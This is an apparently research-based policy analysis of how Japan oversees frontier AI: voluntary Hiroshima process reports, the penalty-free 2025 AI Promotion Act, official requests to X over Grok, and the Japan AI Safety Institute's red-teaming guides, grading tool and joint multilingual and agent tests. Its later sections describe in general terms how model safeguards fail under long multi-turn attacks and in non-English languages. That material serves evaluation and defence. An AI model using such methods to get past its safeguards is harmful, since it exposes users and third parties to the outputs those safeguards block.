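Pledges to file a report have not reliably predicted which organisations do. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file, but six months later only about 20 of them had done so. Amazon, Mistral and two Japanese AI developers, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, were among those that had not. They may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and set 1 September only as the cut-off for its next analysis. Anthropic filed a report although it had not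 pledged to.

By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than a year without submitting a new report. Their old reports remain on the OECD's website.

Even reports from companies that file promptly can reach readers late. The OECD published 31 of the 35 reports for 2026 on 2 October, including Anthropic's, which is labelled second quarter. An annual report that appears months after its reporting period can't alert a government to a serious incident in time.

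### Two answers to the same question

In the first questionnaire, the OECD asked companies how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. It gave the example of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed their answers on 15 April 2025, and the difference between those answers shows how much the framework leaves for each company to decide.

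OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question in five paragraphs. The company wrote that before releasing its GPT-4o model, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Some had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, as partners.

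Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a single sentence in the same place, referring the reader to the section on internal and external risk assessments in the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Anthropic answered most of the other questions the same way.

A reader can check parts of OpenAI's answer. METR and Apollo are separate organisations, so they could contradict a false account of their work, as could the two governments. The number of testers is harder to confirm because OpenAI cites its own document for it, and the number doesn't show whether the testing was good enough. A reader cannot tell which weaknesses the testers found, which weaknesses OpenAI left in place, or whether anyone argued for delaying the release. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI wrote that such findings "often" lead to further safeguards,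 but it didn't give a figure or explain what happens in the other cases.

Many of Anthropic's answers link to the *Voluntary Commitments* section of its hub, which the company can rewrite and has rewritten since it filed. The section now describes how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that did not exist at the time, so anyone who follows the 2025 report's links today will read later text. The hub has the advantage of being able to be longer and more current than an annual form, and a one-sentence answer is not evidence that Anthropic tests less than OpenAI. But the OECD checks only that links work, so both companies' answers pass.

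Both companies have since filed again under version 2.0, which turns the question about testing into a checklist of many practices, including internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming and incident reports. The checklist makes it easier to see what each company claims to do, but it shows less about how well they do it, because a developer that gives outside testers two days with a model can tick the same box as one that gives them two months.

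### What researchers found in the reports

Three groups have studied the first round. The OECD's working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, describes practices in 20 submissions. The OECD (2025) concluded that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. The OECD did not verify the answers, so larger firms may look more advanced partly because they have more people to write them.

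*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), from the University of Tokyo and two other Japanese universities, draws on interviews with staff at 11 organisations (seven Japanese and four American) of the first 19 to file. It found that some companies wrote their reports for governments, and others for business customers or the general public. Many also reported internal benefits, because preparing the answers often led departments to coordinate with each other. Some had mostly rearranged material they had already published.

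Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. They found the reports hard to compare even at a basic level. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify".

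The study also suggests that the companies under the heaviest public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and steer readers towards documents they control. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by publication. If those ties had any effect, they probably made the study more favourable to the big developers.

None of the three groups published scores, but the Tokyo researchers tried out a sample ranking at a meeting with companies and officials in June 2025. Some participants objected strongly. According to slides from the Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), the companies that had filed reports wanted the framework to stay "voluntary and non-evaluative".

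### Whether publicity disciplines developers

Supporters of public reporting expect it to work through comparison and reputation. A bank choosing between two models can read both suppliers' reports. An engineer can learn that a competitor runs a test her own company has never considered. A developer whose report looks careless may lose customers or recruits, and will want to do better next year. The OECD (2026) argues that comparable information fosters trust and helps good practices spread.

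After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This shows that disclosure can change behaviour, but British companies had to report, and they reported a quantity that anyone could compare from year to year. Reporting under the Hiroshima process is voluntary, AI developers have no equivalent standard unit, and the OECD asks them for very few numbers.

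The best evidence that the Hiroshima framework itself has an effect is the internal coordination that companies described to the Tokyo researchers. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists similar benefits. That coordination is a real gain, particularly for a company that had never written down who is responsible for what. But the evidence comes from the people who wrote the reports, and neither the Tokyo study nor the Brookings study gives an example of a developer delaying a model or adding a safeguard because it had to report.

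Where companies have improved, binding law may be part of the reason. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies in the first round of reporting emphasised that EU legislation influenced how they govern AI. A developer that tests a model to comply with EU law can describe the same test in its Hiroshima report, so the report alone cannot show that the voluntary code had any effect.

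Critics object that self-description without an audit rewards good writing. The Brookings findings support them on the quality of the answers, though nobody has shown that a polished report concealed poor safety work. Outside the framework, Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly traded, and a company may manage a risk it never mentions. Still, companies seem to prefer familiar topics when they choose what to report.

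Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which safeguard addresses each of them. In version 2.0, the OECD asks separately how a company classifies risks and which practices it follows, so readers often can't match the practices to the risks.

A ranking would make reports easier to compare, but Ema and colleagues warn that companies would write for the score, and that crude rankings would ignore differences between industries and cultures. They would leave audits to a separate scheme. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that dislikes its grade can stop filing. Still, developers can face reputational pressure only if outsiders can tell a good report from a bad one. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices.

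Few people may be reading the reports. About half of the respondents to the Brookings survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents, mostly people who already work on AI, through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness is presumably lower among ordinary customers.

Bogen and colleagues propose two remedies that would not require a ranking. Companies could state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Governments in the Friends Group could also count a substantial report in a company's favour when they buy AI. Japan could do this through its own procurement. Anthropic has since suggested going further by letting Hiroshima reports count towards a legal duty.

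## What the 2025 AI Promotion Act lets the government do

Anthropic's suggestion relies on a legal duty to report, which Japan does not yet have. The AI Promotion Act consists mostly of instructions to the state. It creates the AI Strategy Headquarters, calls for a national plan and lists policies for officials to pursue, such as sharing computing power and training specialists. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, classes the Act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and leaves detailed rules for later.

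### Why Japan chose a law without penalties

In February 2024 a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed rules for frontier models that were stricter than the 2025 Act. Under its outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI", the government would have designated certain developers, who would have had to check their models' safety and report to the state.

That July the government set up a study group to examine, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a joint meeting with the government's AI Strategy Council, lists among the group's members a law professor, a practising lawyer, several people from industry associations, the head of J-AISI and one person from an association of consumer advisers. The two bodies issued a report on 4 February 2025 advising the government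 to respect companies' initiative and to regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary effort to deal with a problem.

The advisers' report lists AI risks in a table and names the existing Japanese laws that apply to each. For example, prosecutors can use the Penal Code against someone who uses generative AI to write a computer virus, and a person injured by a malfunctioning self-driving car can turn to product liability law. The advisers found no law for one risk, which is that people lose control of an AI with human-level abilities across many tasks. The laws also cover misuse less fully than the table makes it appear, because the virus provisions target the person who makes the virus, and that is normally not the company whose model helped.

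The advisers accepted that penalties give officials real power. But a law with penalties has to define exactly what it forbids, which takes time and makes the law hard to adapt, and it may hold back the field it regulates. They also thought Japanese companies take the law so seriously that new rules could make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services.

Finally, the advisers argued that a law can have some effect without penalties, because a statutory duty puts pressure on companies at home and abroad. For frontier AI, this is the weakest step in their reasoning. They acknowledged that distance can make it difficult to get foreign companies to comply. They suggested considering rules that explicitly cover foreign companies, and contacting those companies through a Japanese branch or representative where one exists.

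The legal reasoning served the government's economic aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan was far from that goal. FPF points out that the Cabinet Office's summary of the act compares Japan's private investment in AI with the much larger sums in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Stanford University's 2024 index ranked Japan twelfth.

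The advisers held seven study group meetings and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other parties. The education company Benesse described a service, built on another company's AI, that helps children with their school research projects. The advisers cited this example when they predicted that more firms would build on others' models and asked the government to support those firms. Benesse's testimony was about spreading AI and is not a reason to drop rules for frontier developers.

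The public consultation probably came too late to change the basic choice. When it opened in December 2024, the draft already contained the argument about law-abiding Japanese firms, since JEITA objected to that argument in its comment. In January 2025, the month the consultation closed, the Cabinet Office prepared an article-by-article explanation of the bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to parliament. The bill already had an Article 7 on businesses' responsibilities. Officials were therefore well advanced with a different kind of law when they received the thousands of individual comments, many of them in favour of penalties.

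Officials had evidence that the public wanted AI regulated. The advisers' report cites a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. About 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulation, which was about average, but only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The survey had no question about penalties for frontier developers, but its results give little reason to think the public preferred to leave matters to companies.

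American policy was also changing, but the timing limits how much this can explain Japan's choice of voluntary measures. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the US government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, after the Japanese advisers had published their draft. They may have expected the change after Trump's election in November 2024, but their report does not give it as a reason for choosing voluntary measures.

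### What the act asks of companies

Four provisions matter most for oversight.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What the state may ask or do | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Businesses that develop, supply or use AI | Ask them to cooperate with national and local measures | No penalty |
| Article 13 | The state | Issue guidelines and encourage companies to follow them | No penalty |
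| Article 16 | The state | Gather information, analyse harmful cases, give guidance and advice | No penalty |
| Supplementary Article 2 | The government | Review the act and take any measures needed | Companies have nothing to refuse |

Lawyers writing in English disagree about how strong Article 7 is. FPF describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a mild formula that Japanese legislators use when they only want people to try. In the Japanese text, however, "endeavor" applies to making active use of AI, while businesses must cooperate with government measures. FPF worked from a machine translation, which may explain the difference. The stronger wording helps an official press a reluctant company to cooperate, but the official still has no sanction to threaten it with.

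Article 7 makes no exception for foreign businesses, so a frontier developer that offers its chatbot in Japan has the same duty as a Japanese bank that uses the chatbot. This meets part of the advisers' demand for equal treatment. But the duty applies only when there is a government measure to cooperate with, and none of the measures in the act requires a developer to submit a model for testing.

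Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The government issued them in December 2025 to ensure the "appropriateness" of AI research, development and use, and they are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business. The advisers had wanted the new guidelines to follow the Hiroshima principles and encourage voluntary action. A company that ignores them is arguably also failing to cooperate with a state measure under Article 7, but even if a court agreed, the act would give officials no further way to respond.

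Companies had little time to comment on these guidelines. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the consultation on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan had lasted less than a week. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the appropriateness guidelines after a similar process. The law did not require the government to hold either consultation. But the government had justified non-binding measures partly by the need to work with industry, and a few days is not long for a federation to consult its members.

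The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in the same month as the guidelines. The plan sets priorities for ministries, and a second plan replaced it seven months later. The 2025 advisers wanted a central body with statutory authority to ask the ministries for cooperation, because different parts of the government handle research, commercial use and misuse of AI. The plan gives that body a common programme to work from but creates no duties for frontier developers.

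Article 16 comes closest to an oversight power. Under it, the state collects information about trends in AI research, development and use, and analyses cases where developing or using AI for an improper purpose or by inappropriate methods infringed people's rights or interests. Based on the results, the state gives businesses and others "guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures". The act doesn't let officials seize documents, enter an office, test a model without permission or order a developer to fix it.

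It is also unclear how early officials can step in. The passage on harmful cases refers to infringements that have occurred, and a member of the Cabinet Office's 2026 working group pointed out that this makes it hard to ask for a report while harm is only a possibility. But Minoru Kiuchi, the minister who took the bill through parliament, had read the passage more broadly. On 27 May 2025, the day before the act passed, a member of the upper house asked him what the bill would do about sexual images made with AI. According to 国会まるごとナビ, a website that indexes Diet debates and quotes his reply, Kiuchi expected inquiries and guidance under Article 16 where existing law was hard to apply and people's rights "may be infringed".

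The difference matters in the earlier example of a model that can find unknown flaws in a power company's software. A month before release, the model has harmed nobody, so on the narrow reading officials could only ask about it as part of collecting information on technical trends. On Kiuchi's reading, they could treat it as a possible case of harm and advise the developer to delay release. The developer may decline either way, so the broader reading helps only if officials know the model exists and the developer is willing to listen.

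The review clause has turned out to be the act's most consequential provision. It requires the government to examine how the act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take "necessary measures" if the examination calls for them. The clause sets no deadline, and officials used it to begin a review in October 2026, less than fourteen months after the act took full effect.

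### Whether officials can publish a company's name

Some lawyers tell clients that the government can publicly name companies that behave badly. FPF calls this "name and shame" enforcement and suggests it may be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies value their reputation highly. FPF relies on Japanese press reports that the government would probably have this power in serious cases.

Article 16 does not mention publishing names, but the act can plausibly be read to allow it. The best argument for this reading rests on the words "information and other necessary measures". The 2025 advisers recommended giving guidance and information to the public as well as to businesses, and a warning about an unsafe service is of little use to the public unless it identifies the service. However, Kiuchi's answer of 27 May 2025 mentions inquiries, guidance, advice and information, but not the publication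 of names.

The act also contains no procedure for publishing a company's name. Article 16 does not specify how serious a case must be, whether the company can respond first, or how it could have its name cleared. The 2025 advisers had warned that requests for cooperation should respect due process and not allow arbitrary use of power. An official who wanted to follow that advice would probably hesitate to publish a name based on a general phrase.

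In practice, a minister can name a company at a press conference, as one did in January 2026. A Japanese electronics maker named this way might lose customers and its managers might be embarrassed, but a foreign developer already under investigation on several continents has less to lose from another critical announcement.

### How official requests work without legal force

Guidance under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act belongs to a long Japanese tradition of administrative guidance, in which officials get companies to do things that no law requires. An official asks a company to do something, or to stop doing it, to achieve a policy aim within the official's area of responsibility. The request may be a recommendation, a piece of advice or a telephone call.

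The Administrative Procedure Act limits such guidance. Officials have to rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat a company unfavourably for refusing, so they cannot lawfully punish a frontier AI developer for rejecting their advice. They also have to make clear what they are asking for and who is responsible for the request. Parliament wrote these rules to protect companies from informal pressure that they could not challenge in court.

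Domestic companies usually comply anyway, largely for the reasons Yoshinaga gives. For example, a bank that gets an inconvenient request about its chatbot knows it will need the financial regulator's approval for something else next year. The regulator may not retaliate if the bank refuses, but the bank would rather stay on good terms. Complying can also be easy, since officials often consult the industry before making a request.

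Few of these reasons apply to a frontier developer with little presence in Japan. It doesn't need an AI licence to offer a model there, so it has no approval to lose. Its legal department may receive the advice while also handling letters from the EU and California. A member of the 2026 working group pointed out that officials have nobody to write to if a developer releases a model's weights anonymously.

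Some foreign developers, however, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have Japanese subsidiaries. A company trying to win Japanese customers has good commercial reasons to respond to a government request. Those reasons are strongest when the request is easy to meet. They might not be enough to persuade a company to delay a major release, and there is no public example of Japanese officials advising one to do so.

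### Requests to OpenAI, X and ByteDance

The government has publicly confronted at least three foreign companies over generative AI since 2025. All three cases concerned images or video, and public accounts do not clearly show that officials used Article 16 in any of them.

The first involved Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In 2025 the government asked OpenAI for improvements because people were using Sora to make videos that closely resembled Japanese anime, according to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama, *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualised images* (2026). The report does not give the legal basis for the request or describe OpenAI's response.

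The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is better documented. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people and post sexualised versions. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the change applied to all X users, including paying subscribers.

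Two days later, on 16 January, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make immediate improvements. Onoda said the company had not replied, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). If the situation did not improve, the government would promptly examine every option, "including legal measures". Officials also sent written questions about how X prevents AI images from violating people's privacy and their rights over their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). They asked the company to report its plan for dealing with the problem.

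Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance based on the AI Promotion Act if it saw no improvement, which suggests that the January request came before any formal guidance under Article 16. The written questions could count as information gathering under the same article, but the published accounts do not describe them that way, so it is unclear whether the government used Article 16 in the Grok case.

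The case is also weak evidence that Japanese requests work. xAI had announced its restriction before Onoda spoke. Onoda did not say when the Cabinet Office wrote to X, so the request may have come before the announcement, but many other governments were pressing the company at the same time. Canada, California, the European Union and France had opened inquiries, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok. The risk of losing whole markets gives a company a stronger reason to change its product than a request from the Japanese government does. Japan did have some commercial influence, because X reportedly has tens of millions of users there.

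A month later, on 13 February 2026, Onoda said the government had directed the Chinese company ByteDance to act on illegal content that appeared to contain copyrighted Japanese characters (Kwaak, 2026, *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters*). The legal basis for this direction is also unclear.

These cases are a poor model for the oversight of frontier AI because anyone with an account could see the images. Victims, journalists and rights holders could collect the evidence themselves, and officials could tell that something was wrong without information from the developers. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is not visible on a social network in the same way.

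A law on large online platforms gives the Japanese government stronger powers over X than the AI Promotion Act does. Under that law, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) can demand reports from companies that have to publish certain information. MIC demanded and reviewed these reports, and found that Google and X Corp had not published everything required. In July 2026 it issued formal recommendations instructing both companies to correct and republish the material by 31 August. Publishing missing information is a far smaller matter than changing an AI model, but MIC could cite a defined duty, collect reports and set a deadline. The Cabinet Office could do none of these when it wrote to X about Grok.

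### What the government learned from its own inquiries

The working group reviewing the act first met on 28 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, one member, whom the minutes do not name, gave the opinion that the voluntary system for gathering information under Article 16 was working in some places and not in others, and that Japan might have reached the point where the law should require certain disclosures.

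Another comment exposed a gap in the older laws that the 2025 advisers had relied on. Sector laws mostly apply close to the point where AI is used, such as in a hospital or a bank. They do not cover the stage when a developer is training and experimenting with a model. In the power company example, the developer's testers make their discovery during this stage.

The group's draft outline of 18 November went further, finding that some businesses had not cooperated with its inquiries, 日本時事新聞 reported. The government has not publicly tied any other inquiries to Article 16. The group named no businesses, so X's silence in mid-January does not show that X was one of them. It is also unclear what the group meant by a failure to cooperate, which could range from ignoring a letter to leaving trade secrets out of an answer.

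Even so, the admission deserves some weight. Four of the group's seven members had attended the February 2025 meeting at which the government's advisers completed their work on a law without penalties, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. They were also applying a principle from that earlier report, which had reserved legal regulation for problems that voluntary effort could not be expected to solve. Officials needed information from companies to find out where voluntary effort was falling short, but Article 16 let the companies decide whether to provide it. Some declined, which left the government without the information but gave it an example of voluntary effort failing.

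## What Japan's AI Safety Institute tests and how it works with institutes abroad

When Japanese officials question a developer about a model, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has the job of judging the answers. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI promises technical support for inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, for instance on deepfakes and copyright infringement. It also plans to evaluate how people could misuse frontier AI. But when it set out these plans in March 2026, it had about 30 staff and had not yet built the environment for running such tests.

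### A small secretariat under many ministries

J-AISI is a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI and the Digital Agency supervise. According to a July overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part in its work. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a committee under J-AISI's director plans projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

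J-AISI's mandate is to help the government study AI safety and develop standards, to bring Japanese companies and researchers together, and to work towards international agreement. It has no authority to approve or inspect models, or to make developers hand them over or act on test results, so its influence depends on whether ministries and companies choose to listen to it. The government now plans to give it a statutory role.

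J-AISI has few staff for such a wide subject. It counts fairness, privacy, security and transparency as parts of AI safety, and its staff, some of them part-time, deal with everything from the quality of training data to cyberattacks. J-AISI says the British institute has about 200 staff, and the American institute and the EU AI Office about 60 each.

Japanese politicians treat the British institute as the model. In December 2025 *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, an emergency proposal from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy group, named it as the benchmark for both the quality and the number of J-AISI's staff. The proposal called for J-AISI to grow from 30 people to 60, starting with money from that year's supplementary budget, but 60 would still be less than a third of the British institute's staff. Four days later the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which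 called for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately. At the end of March it still had about 30 people.

J-AISI blames a shortage of AI specialists and limits on public-sector pay. The party wanted J-AISI to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, and it asked for stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and METI. It also wanted every ministry to second officials to J-AISI. That would spread knowledge of AI through the government, but officials without technical skills can't replace specialists who know how to break into computer networks.

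J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organization". Its members work under different rules for handling information and answer to several layers of management, which J-AISI admits makes quick responses difficult. This structure could also discourage developers from sharing unreleased models, because they would have to trust every organisation whose staff could see the models or the test results.

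### Guides and tools that help companies test their own products

Most of what J-AISI has produced is for Japanese companies. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* lists ten things to check in a system built on a language model: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. It describes a desired state for each. For harmful output, for example, the system should be able to control its responses about terrorism and crime.

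A companion guide explains red-teaming. J-AISI revised both guides in March 2025 and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide, based on a trial with a prototype AI system.

Companies found it hard to turn this advice into tests. To check a chatbot for harmful output, a company needs dangerous questions, a way to put them to the chatbot and a way to grade thousands of answers. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released a free tool with sample data and open source code, which companies can adapt to their own products. The tool uses one AI system to grade another's answers, because there are too many for people to read.

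The next month J-AISI brought together about ten companies to try the tool and suggest improvements. The named members include Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, SB Intuitions and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The group's findings appear in J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026).

The members' most basic complaint was the lack of clear thresholds. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to three questions in a thousand, the tool can count the failures, but the company still has to decide whether three is too many. Members said this leaves staff unsure of their decisions and can delay the use of generative AI. They asked for minimum and recommended standards for different situations.

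They also found technical gaps, several of which would matter for frontier models:

- An attacker may need a long conversation to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the tool needs better tests for attacks that build up over several turns.
- For an AI agent, testers have to examine its actions and the systems it can reach as well as its answers.
- The AI that grades the answers has biases of its own and may grade the same answer differently on another day. The members suggested comparing the verdicts of several graders.
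- Testers usually see only a model's answers. Examining its internal workings might reveal more, but the members expected serious technical difficulties and high costs.

J-AISI and the companies left the detailed requirements for these improvements to the 2026 financial year. They also interviewed four outside experts, three of them with legal expertise. Their advice included designing the evaluations so that companies can use the results as evidence of reasonable care. This would give firms a good reason to run the tests, particularly if Japanese courts come to treat official guidance as the standard for negligence. But firms would also have a reason to choose easy questions, unless J-AISI or someone else decides what a proper test contains.

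J-AISI runs its sector pilots through a working group set up in March 2025. More than 30 organisations take part in its four subgroups, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). The subgroups try out evaluations on real uses of AI that they choose. A hospital system and a warehouse robot need different tests even if they contain the same language model. A frontier developer in California is unlikely to run those tests for every Japanese customer.

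| Work | Main users | Use in overseeing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming guides, revised March 2025 | Companies that develop or supply AI systems | Common questions and procedures, but no verdict on any model |
| Open evaluation tool, September 2025 | The same companies | Could test the safeguards of a model that the tester can already use |
| Sector pilots, from March 2025 | Healthcare, robotics and other firms | Tests of finished products that may contain a frontier model |
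| Joint exercises with foreign institutes, 2025 | Government evaluators | Direct tests of language models and agents, mainly to improve methods |
| Environment for third-party evaluation, planned in March 2026 | J-AISI | Intended for evaluating the misuse of frontier AI |

The guides and the tool offer limited help with the most dangerous models because testing a safeguard is different from testing a capability. An evaluator tests a safeguard by asking the model for something harmful and seeing whether it refuses. To test a capability, the evaluator tries to find out how much harm the model could do if the refusals failed. In the power company example, the evaluator would build an isolated copy of the company's network and let the model attack it, preferably using a version of the model without safeguards. This takes skilled attackers and a developer willing to provide that version.

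The closest item in J-AISI's guide is that a system should cause no significant harm even if people use it for unintended purposes. A company can apply this fairly easily to a customer chatbot, but for a frontier model the item doesn't specify how capable an attacker the evaluator should assume, how long the attack should last, or how much help from the model would be too much.

### What J-AISI's agreements with developers cover

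J-AISI has signed memoranda of cooperation with two frontier developers. Its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes the first, signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, as an agreement to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of AI models. The second, signed with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, covers views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, including safety questions particular to certain industries, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

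Neither summary mentions giving J-AISI access to a model, before or after release, or says whether J-AISI could publish its findings. The companies may have agreed to more in private, but J-AISI's annual report makes that unlikely for the period up to March 2026. In it, J-AISI noted that the British and American institutes work with companies to evaluate models, and that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind.

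The American government obtained more from the same two companies in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, announced memoranda in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) that set up a framework for its institute to receive access to their major new models. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cybersecurity Dive later reported that CAISI would also evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before their release. These arrangements rest on agreements with the companies too, so the difference between soft law and hard law doesn't fully explain the gap between Japan and the United States. American evaluators are close to the developers and have the resources of a government that buys from them and can restrict their exports.

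In December 2025 the ruling party proposed a way to close this gap. Its main goal for J-AISI was to have AI developers worldwide commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or offering them. J-AISI would at first rely on help from other public bodies and private firms, and later build the technical ability itself. The party also wanted more agreements with leading developers and a stronger ability to evaluate AI in cyberattack and defence.

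A developer would want to commission a Japanese evaluation if Japanese customers trusted it, or if J-AISI could find faults that others missed, such as safeguards that fail in Japanese. But commissioning the evaluation would make the developer a client, and a client normally helps decide what to test, how long the testing lasts and who sees the result. In the power company example, a developer worried about a bad result could ask J-AISI to test the model on Japanese slang instead of hacking. The party did not explain who would pay, whether J-AISI could publish an unfavourable finding, or what would happen if the developer released the model anyway.

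J-AISI's reorganisation suggests that it has begun to take evaluation more seriously. In March 2026 it had six teams, for planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. Its organisation chart in July showed three, including one called "Evaluation & Research". But a chart is weak evidence of ability. Publishing an evaluation of a frontier model would be the most direct way for J-AISI to show that it can evaluate one.

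### The International Network and its members

J-AISI gets its most direct experience of testing models by testing them jointly with other governments' institutes. The United States convened the International Network in November 2024 and chaired it for the first year, and the United Kingdom has coordinated it since November 2025. The table combines J-AISI's list of network members with staff figures from its annual report.

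| Member | Body | Founded | Approximate staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | 200 |
| United States | CAISI | Before J-AISI | 60 |
| Japan | J-AISI | February 2024 | 30 |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | 60 |
| Singapore | Institute at Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Not given |
| Canada | AI safety institute | November 2024 | Not given |
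| South Korea | AI safety institute | November 2024 | Not given |
| France | INESIA | February 2025 | Not given |
| Australia | AI safety institute | November 2025 | Not given |
| Kenya | Takes part without a listed institute | Not applicable | Not given |

The members have quite different roles. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, whereas J-AISI writes guidance and the Singaporean institute is part of a university. China, which has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States, is not a member.

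At its fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the group agreed to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (J-AISI elsewhere dates the change to February 2026, when the members met in India.) The new name drops the word "safety", which the British had replaced with "security" in their own institute's name a year earlier. It also fairly describes the members' joint work, which has mostly been working out how to measure things.

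### What the joint tests found

The Network's second joint exercise, led by Singapore, tested model safety in different languages. Developers train and test their models mainly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese or Swahili. Singapore and Japan announced a first report on 11 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025) records the work as an evaluation under the Network. The participants published the detailed results that June.

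The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, English, French, Korean, Malay and Telugu. Because the models were open-weight, the institutes could run them without asking a developer for permission. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI system graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

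The participants found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some cases, so an institute that trusted the automatic grades could misjudge a model's safeguards in the institute's own language. Translation also caused problems. A literal translation of an English question about fraud may describe a scheme that nobody in Japan would try, so a model's refusal to help with it shows little about whether it would help a fraudster in Japan.

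These results are useful to Japan, which has few other ways to find out how well foreign developers protect people who write in Japanese. But a test of this size can easily miss rare failures. Spread evenly over ten languages and five kinds of harm, the more than 6,000 prompts come to roughly 120 for each combination. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, 120 prompts would miss the problem almost nine times in ten, while a determined attacker can try far more than a thousand times.

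The third exercise moved on to AI agents. A group led by Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and another led by the United Kingdom tested cybersecurity. Both groups used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of open-weight and closed models.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the outcome depends on much more than the model. An agent asked to break into a practice computer may fail three times and succeed on the fourth, or succeed only with better tools or more time. Two institutes can therefore test the same model on the same task and reach opposite conclusions. The participants focused on these problems of method and did not try to establish how dangerous the models were.

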